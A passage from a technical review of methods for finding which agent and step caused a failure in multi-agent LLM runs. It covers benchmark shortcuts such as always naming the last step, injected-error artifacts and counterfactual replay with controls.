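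The probe had an advantage, though, because it learned from the benchmark's labels and the prompted model did not. It may have learned where in a trace the labelled errors tend to be, or which agents tend to make them, without detecting any mistake. A comparison with a classifier given only the step's position and the agent's name would test this, but the study doesn't include one. Zheng and colleagues trained separate probes at two points in every layer of the model but do not explain how they chose which to report. If they picked the one that did best on the test traces, its score is too high.

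They then tried to get the information into the model's answer with a technique called grafting. It uses attention heads, the parts of a model that determine how much each earlier word influences the next one. On the training traces, they identified "locator" heads, whose attention most often fell on the labelled step, and "writer" heads, which contributed most to the step number in the model's answer. When the model reads a new trace, up to five locator heads vote for a step, and the program adjusts the writer heads to make the model more likely to output that step's number.

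Grafting beat the best prompt at naming the step for all seven small models, on both short and long traces. Qwen 7B, for example, rose from 14.3% to 30.2% on short traces. Agent accuracy fell in three of the 14 comparisons. The step results show that the heads carry information missing from the models' answers, but that information may be fairly crude. With grafting, the smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, named the step in 38.1% of short traces, more than the 7B model. If grafting were releasing a hidden understanding of the failure, the larger model would probably have done better. Grafting requires access to a model's internals, so developers can't use it on commercial models they reach only through an interface.

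### Counting verdicts over many runs

To decide which agent to improve, a developer may only need to know which one causes the most failures, even if some individual verdicts are wrong. Zhang and colleagues counted how often their three procedures blamed each agent in the 58 Magentic-One runs. All three blamed the WebSurfer most often, and it was also the agent most often at fault in the human labels. For two of the three procedures, the top two agents also matched those in the human labels.

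Counting works when the judge's errors are spread evenly. Suppose that K agents cause N failures, that agent j is at fault in nⱼ of them, and that the judge is right with probability a, whichever agent is at fault. If it blames each of the others equally often when it is wrong, the expected number of verdicts against agent j is

a · nⱼ + (1 − a)(N − nⱼ) / (K − 1).

The ranking of the agents then stays correct on average as long as a is greater than 1/K, the accuracy of a random guess. The differences between agents shrink, but enough runs will still reveal the order.

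If the errors favour one agent, more runs don't help. The following invented example has 100 failures from a team of three and two judges, both of which are right 55% of the time:

| Agent | Failures it caused | Verdicts if errors are spread evenly | Verdicts if the judge often blames the Searcher for the Orchestrator's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 60 | 42 | 15 |
| Searcher | 25 | 31 | 70 |
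| Calculator | 15 | 27 | 15 |

The second judge correctly attributes every error by the Searcher and the Calculator but only a quarter of the Orchestrator's, and it attributes the rest to the Searcher. The developer would therefore try to improve the Searcher, although the Orchestrator causes more than twice as many failures. Judging 10,000 runs would not correct this bias and would make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

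In practice, judges make uneven errors. Chen and colleagues divided the Magentic-One failures into three groups by when the labelled step occurred. The judge found 8% of the early steps, 19% of the middle ones and 52% of the late ones. An Orchestrator's planning mistake often comes early and becomes visible only when another agent acts on it, so a judge may well blame that other agent. In the travel-planning runs of LongRCA Bench, the five existing methods named the labelled role only 3% to 7% of the time, while RCTA named it 41% of the time. The five methods' low scores suggest that they consistently chose the wrong role, and adding up their verdicts over the 685 runs would have given a misleading result.

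The agreement on the WebSurfer is therefore weak evidence that counting works, because a judge that always blamed the WebSurfer, without reading anything, would also have identified the agent most often at fault.

Having a model judge the same trace several times doesn't remove its biases. On TRAIL, Raj and colleagues took a majority vote over four independent answers from Opus 4.8, and the score fell from 0.482 to 0.430. One possible explanation is that the answers shared the same mistakes. Another is that the task in TRAIL is to find all the errors in a trace, and a majority vote discards any error that only one answer contained.

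A developer can correct the counts by labelling a random sample of failures by hand and measuring how often the judge confuses one agent with another. In the example, the sample would show that the judge catches only a quarter of the Orchestrator's errors and never wrongly attributes a failure to it, so the 15 failures attributed to the Orchestrator would imply 15 / 0.25 = 60, the correct number. But the sample has to be fairly large. If it contained 20 of the Orchestrator's failures and the judge caught five, the true rate could be anywhere between 11% and 47%, and the corrected count could be as low as 32. The developer would also have to repeat the labelling after a substantial change to the judge or the team, because either could change which errors the judge misses.

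## Do the benchmark scores measure diagnosis?

A judge can name the labelled step without diagnosing the failure. For example, if most labels in a benchmark fall on the last step, a program that always names the last step will score well without reading the traces. Two audits from October 2026 looked for such shortcuts. Naagarajan and Streif measured how well a step's position predicts the label, and Xu and Gao tested other clues, such as the wording of a single step. Both audits found benchmarks on which a simple rule does at least as well as a language model.

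### Always naming the last step

Naagarajan and Streif built a collection of failed runs on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Each run has only one agent, so the task is to find the step that caused the failure. On three sets of these runs, always choosing the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. GPT-4o did worse on all three sets, even though it had read the runs.

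The rule works because most of these agents gave up, and the label marks where they did, nearly always at or near the end. A run has a decisive step only if replay finds a point of no return, the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right final state. In the researchers' larger collection, replay confirmed such a step in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). On 38 failures with a confirmed step, the best positional rule was right 44% of the time and random choice 42.5%. This is a weak test because the runs are so short that random choice does well, but the confirmed steps were clearly not concentrated at the end.

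The 11% is not the share of failures with a decisive error in Zhang and colleagues' sense. If an agent misreads a refund rule and hands the customer over to a human, correcting the misreading might have saved the run, even though no action put the goal out of reach. The measured share also depends heavily on the agent and the task. On the same airline tasks, it ranged from 35% with one model to zero with another, and on telephone-support tasks from a newer version of τ-bench, it was 87%.

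### Subtracting what position achieves

Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting a method's gain over position, which they call positional lift:

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best positional rule.

They consider three simple rules, one that always names the first step, one the middle step and one the last. Picking the best rule on the same traces used to test the method would slightly inflate that rule's score, so they also pick it on a random half of the traces, score it on the other half, and average the results over many random splits.

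For example, RAFFLES, which uses language models to reason over the trace, identified the labelled step in 65 of the 126 short Who&When traces (51.6%). Always choosing the first step is right in 20 of them (15.9%), so the lift over that baseline is 35.7 points.

The table applies the same subtraction to other published results on Who&When, whose traces do come from teams of agents. AgenTracer is a model trained to attribute failures, and CORRECT and CHIEF are other attribution methods. Brackets show 95% intervals.

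| Method | Accuracy, short traces | Lift in points | Accuracy, long traces | Lift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | 51.6% | 35.7 (25 to 46) | 27.6% | 15.5 (2 to 29) |
| AgenTracer | 42.9% | 27.0 (16 to 37) | 20.7% | 8.6 (−5 to 21) |
| CORRECT | 38.1% | 22.2 (12 to 33) | 17.2% | 5.1 (−7 to 17) |
| CHIEF | – | – | 29.3% | 17.2 (2 to 31) |
| Best single procedure in the original study | 25.4% | 9.5 (−1 to 19) | 8.6% | −3.4 (−14 to 7) |

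RAFFLES keeps a clear advantage over guesses based on position on both short and long traces. AgenTracer and CORRECT keep one only on the short traces, and CHIEF keeps one on the long traces. The original study's procedures do not clearly beat such guesses on either kind.

Three rules are a weak baseline, though. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the second step is right in 26% of the short traces, slightly more often than the best GPT-4o procedure of 2025. RAFFLES still beats this rule by about 26 points, AgenTracer by 17 and CORRECT by 12.

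They computed the positional baseline for 14 sets of traces from five collections:

| Collection | Sets | Best positional rule | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own customer-service runs | 5 | 11% to 96% | 11% to 50% |
| Who&When | 2 | 14% (short), 11% (long) | 12%, 4% |
| TRAIL | 2 | 13%, 0% | 6%, 3% |
| ProcessBench (solutions to mathematics problems) | 4 | 16% to 23% | 14% to 21% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 1 | 5% | about 1.5% |

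The very high figures all come from Naagarajan and Streif's own runs, where the labelling convention puts most labels at the end. They acknowledge this and base their claim about the field on the other collections, where position helps much less.

They also ran several methods themselves and made 30 comparisons with a positional rule. Six showed a significant gain, all on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution. On its school-level problems, a seven-billion-parameter model found 52% of the errors and the positional rule found 19%, so the correction still leaves a gain when a model can do the task. None of the methods they ran on agents' traces showed a significant gain, but these used GPT-4o and fairly small open models, so the result is weak evidence about current judges.

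If the last step is at fault in 96% of runs, a method that is always right scores only four points higher than the rule of always blaming the last step. A small lift on such a set cannot distinguish a good method from a bad one, so lift should not be read as the share of failures that a method diagnoses correctly.

### Injected errors that one step reveals

In the museum run, 1,200,000 is a true visitor figure, and a reader can tell that it is the wrong one only by comparing it with the user's question. Xu and Gao call such a comparison a cross-step check, and they designed four tests of whether a benchmark score depends on it:

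- Input restriction: give a simple program only part of the trace, such as one step at a time, and see whether it can predict the label.
- Cue following: move a clue while leaving the error where it is, and see whether the judge's answer moves or its accuracy falls.
- Residual accuracy: score the judge on the traces that the simple program gets wrong.
- Aggregation: change the mix of failures or the scoring metric, and see whether the ranking of methods changes.

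Xu and Gao began with Who&When Pro, whose errors come from an instruction inserted into the agent's prompt. Two of its eight text frameworks, ALFAgent and smolagents, record the agent's reasoning at each step. They trained a classifier that counts words and scores each step separately, without seeing the task or the rest of the run. It found the faulty step from the reasoning alone in all 311 ALFAgent traces and in 95% of the 3,276 smolagents traces. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 59% of the ALFAgent traces when it read them whole.

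The classifier relied on common words such as "already", "so" and "now". An agent that has been told to skip a check tends to write that it has already done the check and can now move on. Deleting stock phrases such as "repetitive loop" barely reduced its accuracy. Some of the inserted errors, such as mistaking a CD for a cellphone, may be obvious, and Xu and Gao cannot separate obvious mistakes from traces of the injection. Either way, a high score on these runs does not require comparing steps.

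Both of these frameworks have a single agent, but labels are predictable in teams too. In Who&When Pro's Magentic-One traces, always naming the last step is right 56% of the time. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that blaming whichever agent acted first is right 57% of the time on average across the multi-agent frameworks. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, scored 58.5%.

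RecordRoute is a trained method that, like Xu and Gao's classifier, scores each step separately by its words and letter sequences. It found 90.9% of the labelled steps in Who&When Pro, and 86.8% when Duan and colleagues masked the words that carry the content. On frameworks it had not seen in training, it found 49.0%, about the same as always naming the last step (49.4%). On the natural failures in TraceElephant, it found 27.1%. Duan and colleagues present RecordRoute as a method of diagnosis and do not discuss shortcuts, but a program that had mainly learned to recognise injected text would produce much the same pattern of scores. TraceElephant also has longer traces and only about 200 examples to learn from, so the whole drop can't be attributed to injection.

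### What a judge learns from such labels

ALFAgent traces contain a second clue. The run continues after the injected error, but the log contains no more reasoning, so the last step with reasoning is the faulty one in 310 of the 311 traces.

Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small open models on these labels, training each model twice and testing it on tasks it had not seen. Before training, the models found 5.5% and 51.4% of the errors, and afterwards both found at least 99.7%. They then filled the empty fields after the error with plausible reasoning about the task, leaving the error unchanged. The two trained versions of the smaller model lost 98 and 99 points, and those of the larger model lost 36 and 31. The same text lowered GPT-4.1's score by four points and Claude Sonnet 5's by nine.

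The fine-tuned models' answers rarely moved to the step that was now the last one with reasoning. Their wrong answers were scattered over the steps after the error, so checking only whether answers followed the clue would not have revealed the problem. A control helps to rule out the added text itself as the cause. In one version of the smaller model, adding a generic sentence to every step after the error lowered the score by 59 points, while adding the same sentence to every step before the error did not lower it.

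A developer who chose a judge by its score on this benchmark would prefer the fine-tuned models to GPT-4.1. But in a real failure, the agent normally keeps reasoning after its mistake, and the fine-tuned models would then often blame a later step.

### Rankings that depend on the mix or the metric

On AFTraj-2K, the methods that do well on injected failures differ from those that do well on natural ones. Xu and Gao compared two language-model judges with two classifiers trained on AFTraj's labels. One classifier uses only the words of the current turn, and the other, the probe, uses a small model's internal activations.

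| Method | Whole test | Natural failures | Injected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 62.0% | 30.9% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7% | 54.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 54.5% | 48.1% |
| Classifier of single turns | 50.3% | 20.0% | 65.7% |

The probe comes first overall because two-thirds of the test failures are injected. It leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 13.9 points on injected failures and trails it by 23.6 on natural ones. The two would tie if 63% of the failures were injected (13.9w = 23.6(1 − w), where w is the injected share), and the test has 66%. The uncertainty about that tie point runs from 38% to 92%, so the test cannot reliably rank the two overall. For failures that agents produce on their own, DeepSeek is clearly the better choice on these figures.

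The kind of task may explain part of the contrast. Among failures on web research and similar tasks, the classifiers' advantage on injected errors shrinks from about 46 points to between 8 and 13, and the remaining advantage could be due to chance.

Labels can also be predictable when the failures are natural. In a separate experiment on 320 natural failures, Xu and Gao trained a classifier using only a turn's role, position, length and two formatting marks. It picked the labelled turn 63% of the time. It may have partly learned patterns in how the language models labelled these failures.

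On Aegis, the weakness is in the micro-F1 metric. Blaming every agent in every run scores 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. On exact match, that strategy scores 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 20.7%. Inconsistent capitalization and spacing in the agents' names account for a little of the near-tie on micro-F1. When those differences are ignored, GPT-4.1 leads by 4.3 points on micro-F1 and 19.5 points on exact match.

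In all these cases, the procedure that produced the labels left a pattern in them, through a convention about where to put the label, an instruction that changed the agent's wording, or a log that stopped recording. A program can learn the pattern and score well on new traces from the same procedure, so testing on held-out traces does not reveal the problem.

### Evidence that judges use more than these clues

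Judges that were not trained on the labels mostly don't exploit them, even though the labels are predictable. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave 361 correct answers on the original ALFAgent traces. When Xu and Gao extended the reasoning to the end of the run, neither judge changed any of those answers to the new last step. Rewording the faulty step changed each judge's accuracy by less than two points. The judges were also much worse when the text of the faulty step described the fault. GPT-4.1 found 15% of the errors whose text mentioned a repetitive loop or a lack of earlier actions to repeat, and 68% of the others.

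Removing all of the agents' reasoning cut the judges' accuracy by more than 40 points, so the judges use its content, but this doesn't show that they compare it with earlier steps. Residual accuracy on ALFAgent cannot show whether they do, because the classifier leaves no errors for the judges to find.

A step's position is also a poor guide to people's labels for natural failures. Duan and colleagues found that on TraceElephant, always naming the first, middle or last step is right 5.5%, 8.7% and 2.3% of the time, compared with about 30% for Chen and colleagues' best judges.

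*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) provides a further check by scoring repairs. A judge got credit only if its correction made the agent succeed when the run continued from the corrected step. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45 points when it could choose which step to correct and 28 when it had to correct the last one.

### Which scores are too high, and which too low

The scores most likely to overstate diagnostic ability are those of methods trained and tested on injected failures from the same source, especially Who&When Pro. Micro-F1 on Aegis overstates how well a method identifies the faulty agents. GPT-4o's 25.5% on short Who&When traces is higher than the 19% for random choice, but no better than always naming the second step.

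The best later results are still better than a rule that always blames the same step. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, Luo and colleagues scored at best 52.4% on short traces and 36.2% on long ones. The best fixed positions that Naagarajan and Streif found, the second step for short traces and the ninth for long ones, are right 26.0% and 13.4% of the time. The judge is therefore ahead by 26 and 23 points, and its whole confidence interval lies above the rule's score in both cases. These leads differ much less than the raw scores do, so current judges may lose less skill on long traces than the raw scores suggest. Zheng and colleagues' probe, which reads a small model's activations, also beats the fixed position on short traces, at 47.6%, although it could still have learned which agents tend to be at fault.

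Other scores understate how well judges diagnose failures. A single label counts other defensible answers as wrong, as In and colleagues objected. A judge may also be answering a different question from the annotators. *DoVer* points out that the standard all-at-once prompt for Who&When omits the guidance the annotators followed. Naagarajan and Streif tested the effect of such an omission on their own runs by telling a judge that, when an agent gives up, the label is the point where it did so. The judge's accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of airline runs and from 5% to 31% on another. It still trailed the last-step rule, but much of its original error came from not knowing this labeling convention.

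### What to report with a score

Readers can't interpret an accuracy figure without information about the labels. Any report of accuracy should state whether the failures were natural or injected, who or what labelled them, which rule determined the label when a run contained several mistakes, and how many of the labelled steps replay has confirmed as decisive. The judge's prompt should contain the same rule that was used for labelling.

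A report of a method's accuracy should also give the accuracy of the best positional rule and of a classifier that reads one step at a time, both chosen or trained on other tasks, with an interval for the difference. It should give separate figures for natural failures, injected failures, and the traces that the positional rule gets wrong, as well as the number of traces that the rule gets right and the method misses. For example, on Who&When Pro's traces from one video-analysis system, a rule that always names the last step missed 45 errors. GPT-4.1 found 27 of those but missed 39 that the rule got right. A method trained on labels also needs a test on frameworks absent from its training, and another in which the known clues have moved.

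Claiming that a method finds causes, and not just labels, requires more evidence. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* argues that researchers should either carry out the correction in each case or validate the method on a representative sample of failures where the correction has been carried out. The second option would let a developer keep using an inexpensive judge that only reads logs, as long as the developer knows its error rate on such a sample.

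## Can re-running the system show which step caused the failure?

A developer can test directly whether an error was decisive by returning the run to an earlier point, changing what happened there, and letting the agents continue. Researchers call this counterfactual replay.

### The procedure and its control

To test step t of a failed run, the developer does the following:

1. Restore everything to its state just before step t, including the files and databases the agents use and each agent's context.
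2. Replace the recorded action with a corrected one.
3. Let the agents continue on their own and check the result. Repeat this k times from the same point, because agents act partly at random.
4. Return to the same point, put the original action back, and let the agents continue another k times.
5. Subtract the success rate in step 4 from the success rate in step 3.

Step 4 is the control. Suppose a web-browsing agent opened an unhelpful page at step 12. When the developer substitutes a better page, the team succeeds in three of five continuations (60%). When the agent opens the original page again, the team still succeeds in two of five (40%), because a later agent sometimes finds the information elsewhere. The estimated effect of the correction is therefore 60% − 40% = 20 percentage points.

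Even those 20 points are weak evidence. If the correction did nothing and five of the ten continuations were going to succeed anyway, at least three of those five would fall in the corrected group half the time. The developer would need about 97 continuations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the success rate from 40% to 60%. With five of each, the developer can detect only large effects, such as five successes against one.

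Runs vary a good deal even when the model's temperature is zero. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failures from three multi-agent frameworks. When they reran each task from the beginning, the same failure recurred 68% of the time. Their replay program, SymTrace, raised this to 81% by holding the run fixed up to a chosen step. It restarts the system, checks that each request to a model or tool matches the record, and returns the recorded response. From the chosen step onward, the models and tools respond live.

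The best of three methods that started the task again repaired only 6.9% of the failures in up to three attempts, so most runs that avoided the original failure presumably failed in another way. A single intervention at a suspicious step repaired 20.2%. This favours targeted repair, although the methods differed both in the advice they gave and in where they restarted the run.

### Drawing a decision again

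In Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, the same model makes the decision at a step again, so nobody has to propose a correction. The software can also change a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that step on. A developer could switch models to find out whether a stronger agent would have avoided the failure.

The method selects the latest step with a measurable effect, so with too few repetitions it can miss that step and select an earlier one. In the museum example, where redoing the Searcher's report makes the run succeed one time in ten, five attempts would all fail 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the method would then select the Orchestrator's request. With 30 attempts, all would fail only 4% of the time.

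Shah tested the method on two simulated runs with known causes. The first, described earlier, fails only if two steps both go wrong. The Shapley estimates for those steps were close to the exact values, and an irrelevant third step received a share of about zero. In the second run, the middle of three steps decided the outcome, and the method identified that step. These tests show that the calculations work when the simulation is correct, but not how often the method finds the cause of a real agent's failure.

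### Testing a suspicion about a team

*DoVer* (short for "do-then-verify") applies replay to teams. A team that changes its plan during a run may make a different decisive error under each plan. In one Who&When run, for instance, the team tried four plans, first scrolling through a website and then using its calendar. DoVer therefore splits a run wherever the team replans. For each part, a language model identifies a suspected mistake and writes a new plan or orchestrator instruction. DoVer then restores a checkpoint, inserts the new text, and runs the team from there three times.

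A suspicion counts as supported if at least two of the three continuations succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carry out the change at least twice and still make little progress. It counts as partly supported if they make clear progress but don't succeed. Most of the remaining cases are inconclusive because the agents did not follow the new text.

| Failed Magentic-One runs | Suspicions tested | Continuations that succeeded | Supported | Partly supported | Refuted | Inconclusive |
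|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench tasks from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA tasks from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

Re-running the system refuted one of the judge's suspicions, about a question on a train's arrival time. The judge thought that the WebSurfer had failed to find a data file, but the agent had already opened it. In the re-run, the agent opened the file again as instructed, and the team still failed. A judge that only read the log could have kept its mistaken explanation.

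A refutation applies only to the change the developer tried, though, so the step may still be at fault. The new instruction may have been poor, or a second mistake may have spoiled the run later. Inconclusive tests can also be useful, because they can reveal faults in the design of the team. In one, the Orchestrator told the WebSurfer to jump to the bottom of an article, but the WebSurfer had no tool for doing so. After the researchers added one and improved how the agent handled PDF files, DoVer's interventions solved three tasks whose tests had been inconclusive.

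The reported success rates have no control that repeats the original instruction, so they don't show how much the diagnosis contributed. This matters most for DoVer's highest rate, the 49% of continuations that succeeded for a team of agents solving school mathematics problems. That team had failed only 214 of 2,400 problems on its first attempt, and it might have solved many of those on a second attempt without help. Luan and colleagues' results suggest that unaided recovery is less common on hard web tasks.

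Chen and colleagues tested whether replay makes attribution more accurate. Their judge first proposed candidate steps from the full trace, then re-ran the system from those steps to check them. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. Out of 220 traces, that is a net gain of six correct steps and two correct agents, which is small enough that chance could explain it. Chen and colleagues suggest that replay helps less with identifying the agent because the trace already shows the agents' roles. Replay can't help when the right step isn't among the judge's candidates.

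### Scoring a diagnosis by the repair

Replay can also replace the human label as the test of a diagnosis. In ReplayRCA, published in October 2026, Canale and Soulis give a model a complete failed run and ask it for one step and one replacement action. The score is the difference between two success rates, each over five continuations:

ρ(t, a′) = success rate after the replacement a′ − success rate after the original action aₜ.

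The runs come from a simulated online shop, where an agent handles refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. The program replays every earlier action and checks that each result is identical before it makes the change. Canale and Soulis kept only systematic failures, where the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts and at least four of five continuations from just before its first irreversible action. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps.

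Restarting at a random step and repeating the agent's own action led to success 27.7% of the time. Without the control, a model that chose steps at random and changed nothing would have received credit for those successes.

In one run, the agent sent a customer several refunds for late deliveries but failed the final check because of its e-mail. The 13 models proposed these corrections:

| Correction | Models | Successes after the correction | Successes with the original action | Score |
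|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different e-mail | Seven models | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 43: send a different e-mail | Two models | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up an order | Two models | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up another order | One model | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: refund a larger amount | One model | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The last correction made the result worse. Repeating the original refund at step 42 gave a better result than repeating the e-mail at step 43, probably because the agent could then write a new e-mail.

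Across all 62 failures, Grok 4.7 improved the success rate the most, by 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 the least, by 32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the results do not establish a ranking. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, at which Haiku improved the success rate by 47.4 points.

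Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Some of these may have needed more than one correction, but the rules allowed only one action. With the best of the 13 corrections for each failure, 72.3% of the continuations would have succeeded.

Agreement with other models partly predicted how much a diagnosis would help. Diagnoses that named the step most other models chose improved success by 48 points on average, and other diagnoses improved it by 31. A benchmark with one label per run would have counted all of those other diagnoses as wrong.

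### From one agent to a team

ReplayRCA tests single agents. The same procedure would work for a team, but the scores might not hold, because they come from small models in one simulated shop, and one of those models produced 41 of the 62 failures.

Corrections are also harder to control in a multi-agent system. Canale and Soulis discard or shorten free text in the replacement action so that the diagnosing model can't use it to tell the agent what to do. Handoffs between agents consist largely of free text, so the developer of a multi-agent system can't remove it and has to make sure that each correction uses only information the agent had at that step.

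A replay must also restore each agent's context as it was at the point where the replay starts. Magentic-One's agents clear their contexts whenever the team starts again with a new plan, so a replay that restored the WebSurfer's cleared messages might succeed because of information the agent had lost in the original run. When agents work in parallel, the replay also has to deliver messages in their original order, and DoVer does not cover such systems.

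A repair can also succeed at a later step than the original cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the amount saves the run, and either repair earns full credit. The choice between them doesn't affect who was responsible when there is only one agent, but in a team it can, as with the Orchestrator's request and the Searcher's report in the museum run. A developer looking for the earliest decisive error therefore has to keep testing earlier steps after finding a repair that works.

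### What a restored run can leave out

Restoring an agent's context does not undo actions such as sending an e-mail, paying a supplier or deleting a customer's file, and a replay could repeat them. Shah's method excludes real tools with such side effects, and Luan and colleagues require the developer to reset or isolate anything outside the system. In practice, this usually means using a copy of the database and simulated tools, which may not behave exactly like the real ones.

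Editing the agents' messages is not enough if the mistake has already changed something outside them. Suppose an agent refunds the wrong order and reports that it refunded the right one. Correcting only the report gives the next agent a plausible history that doesn't match the bank account. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* recommends restarting before the mistake or changing the message and the stored data together.

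Saved states can also omit information that affects later steps. The same paper describes a test with simulated tools that failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. The researchers saved 24 states and restored several copies of each. The copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in nine states at the 5% failure rate and 20 states at the 20% rate. The saved states did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved this as well, all 24 matched the original run.

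Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the problem, and so would checking only the final grade, because it was the same every time. The test used no language model, so it doesn't show whether such differences would change what agents do.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs on AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps. With ordinary settings, 42 runs matched the record in their printed output, database changes and final verdict. When the program reset its random numbers before every interaction, 68 matched. Most of the difference was in the text of login tokens, temporary codes that keep a user signed in. When they compared only the database changes and the verdict, the gap shrank from 26 runs to four.

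The looser check can miss differences that matter later. In one case, two restored versions of a run passed all the checks, but the first had 20 separate login tokens and the second had used the same token repeatedly. Logging out cancelled the shared token, so a later request to change a playlist succeeded in the first version and failed in the second. A developer who tested a correction at that point might have mistaken an effect of the login system for an effect of the correction.

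The control gives some protection against errors in the restored copy. If the corrected and original actions both start from the same copy, an error in it affects both groups, and the comparison between them is still fair. But the result applies only to the copy. To apply it to the recorded failure, the developer also needs to check that the copy behaves like the original run when nothing has changed. This may be impossible to check exactly for commercial models, because their answers can vary even at temperature zero. According to Shah, a local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed can repeat its answers exactly.

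### The cost of trying every step

Running five corrected continuations and five controls at every step of a 50-step run takes 500 continuations. Each covers half the run on average, so together they take about as much computation as 250 complete runs. Trying three corrections per step, with five continuations each, doubles that. A run twice as long takes four times the computation, because it has twice as many steps to test and each continuation is twice as long. Adding agents usually makes runs longer and gives the developer more messages to try changing. Looking for failures caused by two steps together would mean testing 1,225 pairs in the 50-step run.

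Trying many steps also produces false leads. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 237 conversations in which a single assistant did worse when it received its instructions in pieces. In each test, they replaced one of the assistant's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and let it continue. Most replacements left the result unchanged, but in 63.7% of the conversations at least one improved it. With about six replacements per conversation, if each had a 10% chance of helping for an unrelated reason, about 47% of conversations would show at least one improvement. A developer who finds a promising step should test it again with new continuations and a control.

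One way to reduce the number of replays is to predict their results. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, first measured how much each event in a trace mattered by removing it and replaying the rest. They then trained a small program to predict these effects without further replays, using 13 features such as an event's place in the flow of messages. On groups of traces it had not been trained on, the program found 93% of the five most influential events, compared with 73% for a simpler version.

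These predictions can suggest where to start, but they don't identify mistakes, because removing a correct and essential message would also have a large effect. Most of the traces were adapted from collections of questions and short tasks, and the replays involved no randomness, so the method may do worse on real teams. Cha and colleagues recommend actual replay when the budget allows.

### Using reading to choose what to replay

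A judge that reads the trace can also choose the steps to test. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how well this might work for coding agents. They inserted single faults into successful runs, kept 1,354 that then failed, and asked a language model to find the fault. The model usually listed several kinds of fault. The right kind was on its list 98.7% of the time and was its first choice 62.0% of the time. The model named the exact step in 36.9% of the runs and came within one step in 57.3%.

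Reading revealed the kind of fault more reliably than the step. The fairest comparison is with the 62.0%, because a list of about three kinds is easier to get right than a single answer. Some of the step errors were minor. When the inserted fault made an agent stop too early, the model always named the next message, which counted as wrong under the exact measure. On 208 natural failures with human labels, the model's first choice was a labelled step 22.6% of the time, compared with 9.7% for a random choice.

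Many faults that a reader might notice do no harm. Only 35.7% of the faults the researchers inserted turned a successful run into a failure. Replay can separate the harmful faults from the harmless ones, and it can also shorten the trace. For most of the failed runs, Wang and colleagues found a small set of steps that produced exactly the same failed tests when replayed alone. The median failed run shrank from 129 steps to eight, which leaves far fewer places to test a correction.

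When the model corrected the step it had diagnosed, 50.3% of 298 natural failures became successes. With up to five corrections, 67.1% became successes. A repair counted only if it worked twice. But the same agent had solved nearly all of these tasks in another run, so it would probably have recovered from some of the failures without a correction. A control that re-ran the failures without corrections would show how many.

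A practical approach is to replay only a few steps that a judge has flagged as suspect. Testing three steps, with five corrected continuations and five controls each, takes 30 continuations instead of 500. If none of the corrections helps, the cause may be an earlier step, several mistakes at once, or the design of the multi-agent system. Researchers also use replay to label training examples for tracer models, which can then attribute failures without re-running the system.

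## Do trained tracers and structural methods do better?

A general-purpose prompt doesn't specify what a judge should look for in a trace. Some researchers have trained models on thousands of labelled failures. Others structure an existing model's analysis, for example by mapping which steps used which information. The best of these methods do far better than GPT-4o did in 2025, but newer models with a good prompt now do about as well as the best-known trained tracer.

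### Training data from repaired and sabotaged runs

That tracer is AgenTracer-8B. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, needed more labelled failures than annotators could supply, so they automated the labelling. They ran six multi-agent frameworks, including MetaGPT, AutoGen and Smolagents, on programming, mathematics and general-assistant tasks. For each failed run, a program then looked for the earliest decisive error:

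1. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reads the run, any error messages and the correct answer.
2. It proposes a small correction to the first step. Its instructions forbid it to give away the full solution.
3. The system continues from the corrected step.
4. If the run now succeeds, the program labels that step and its agent as responsible. Otherwise it tries the next step.

The program also injected failures into successful runs by having DeepSeek-R1 sabotage one step, for example by changing a return statement.

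Together, the two procedures produced 2,476 labelled traces, just over half of them from programming. Zhang, Wang and colleagues do not report how many came from each procedure.

The labels from repaired runs are less certain than they look, because the program tries each correction once and never reruns the original action as a control. If the decisive error is at step 10 and a continuation from any earlier step has a 10% chance of succeeding by luck, the program will label an earlier step as the decisive error 61% of the time (1 − 0.9⁹).

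### Rewarding near misses

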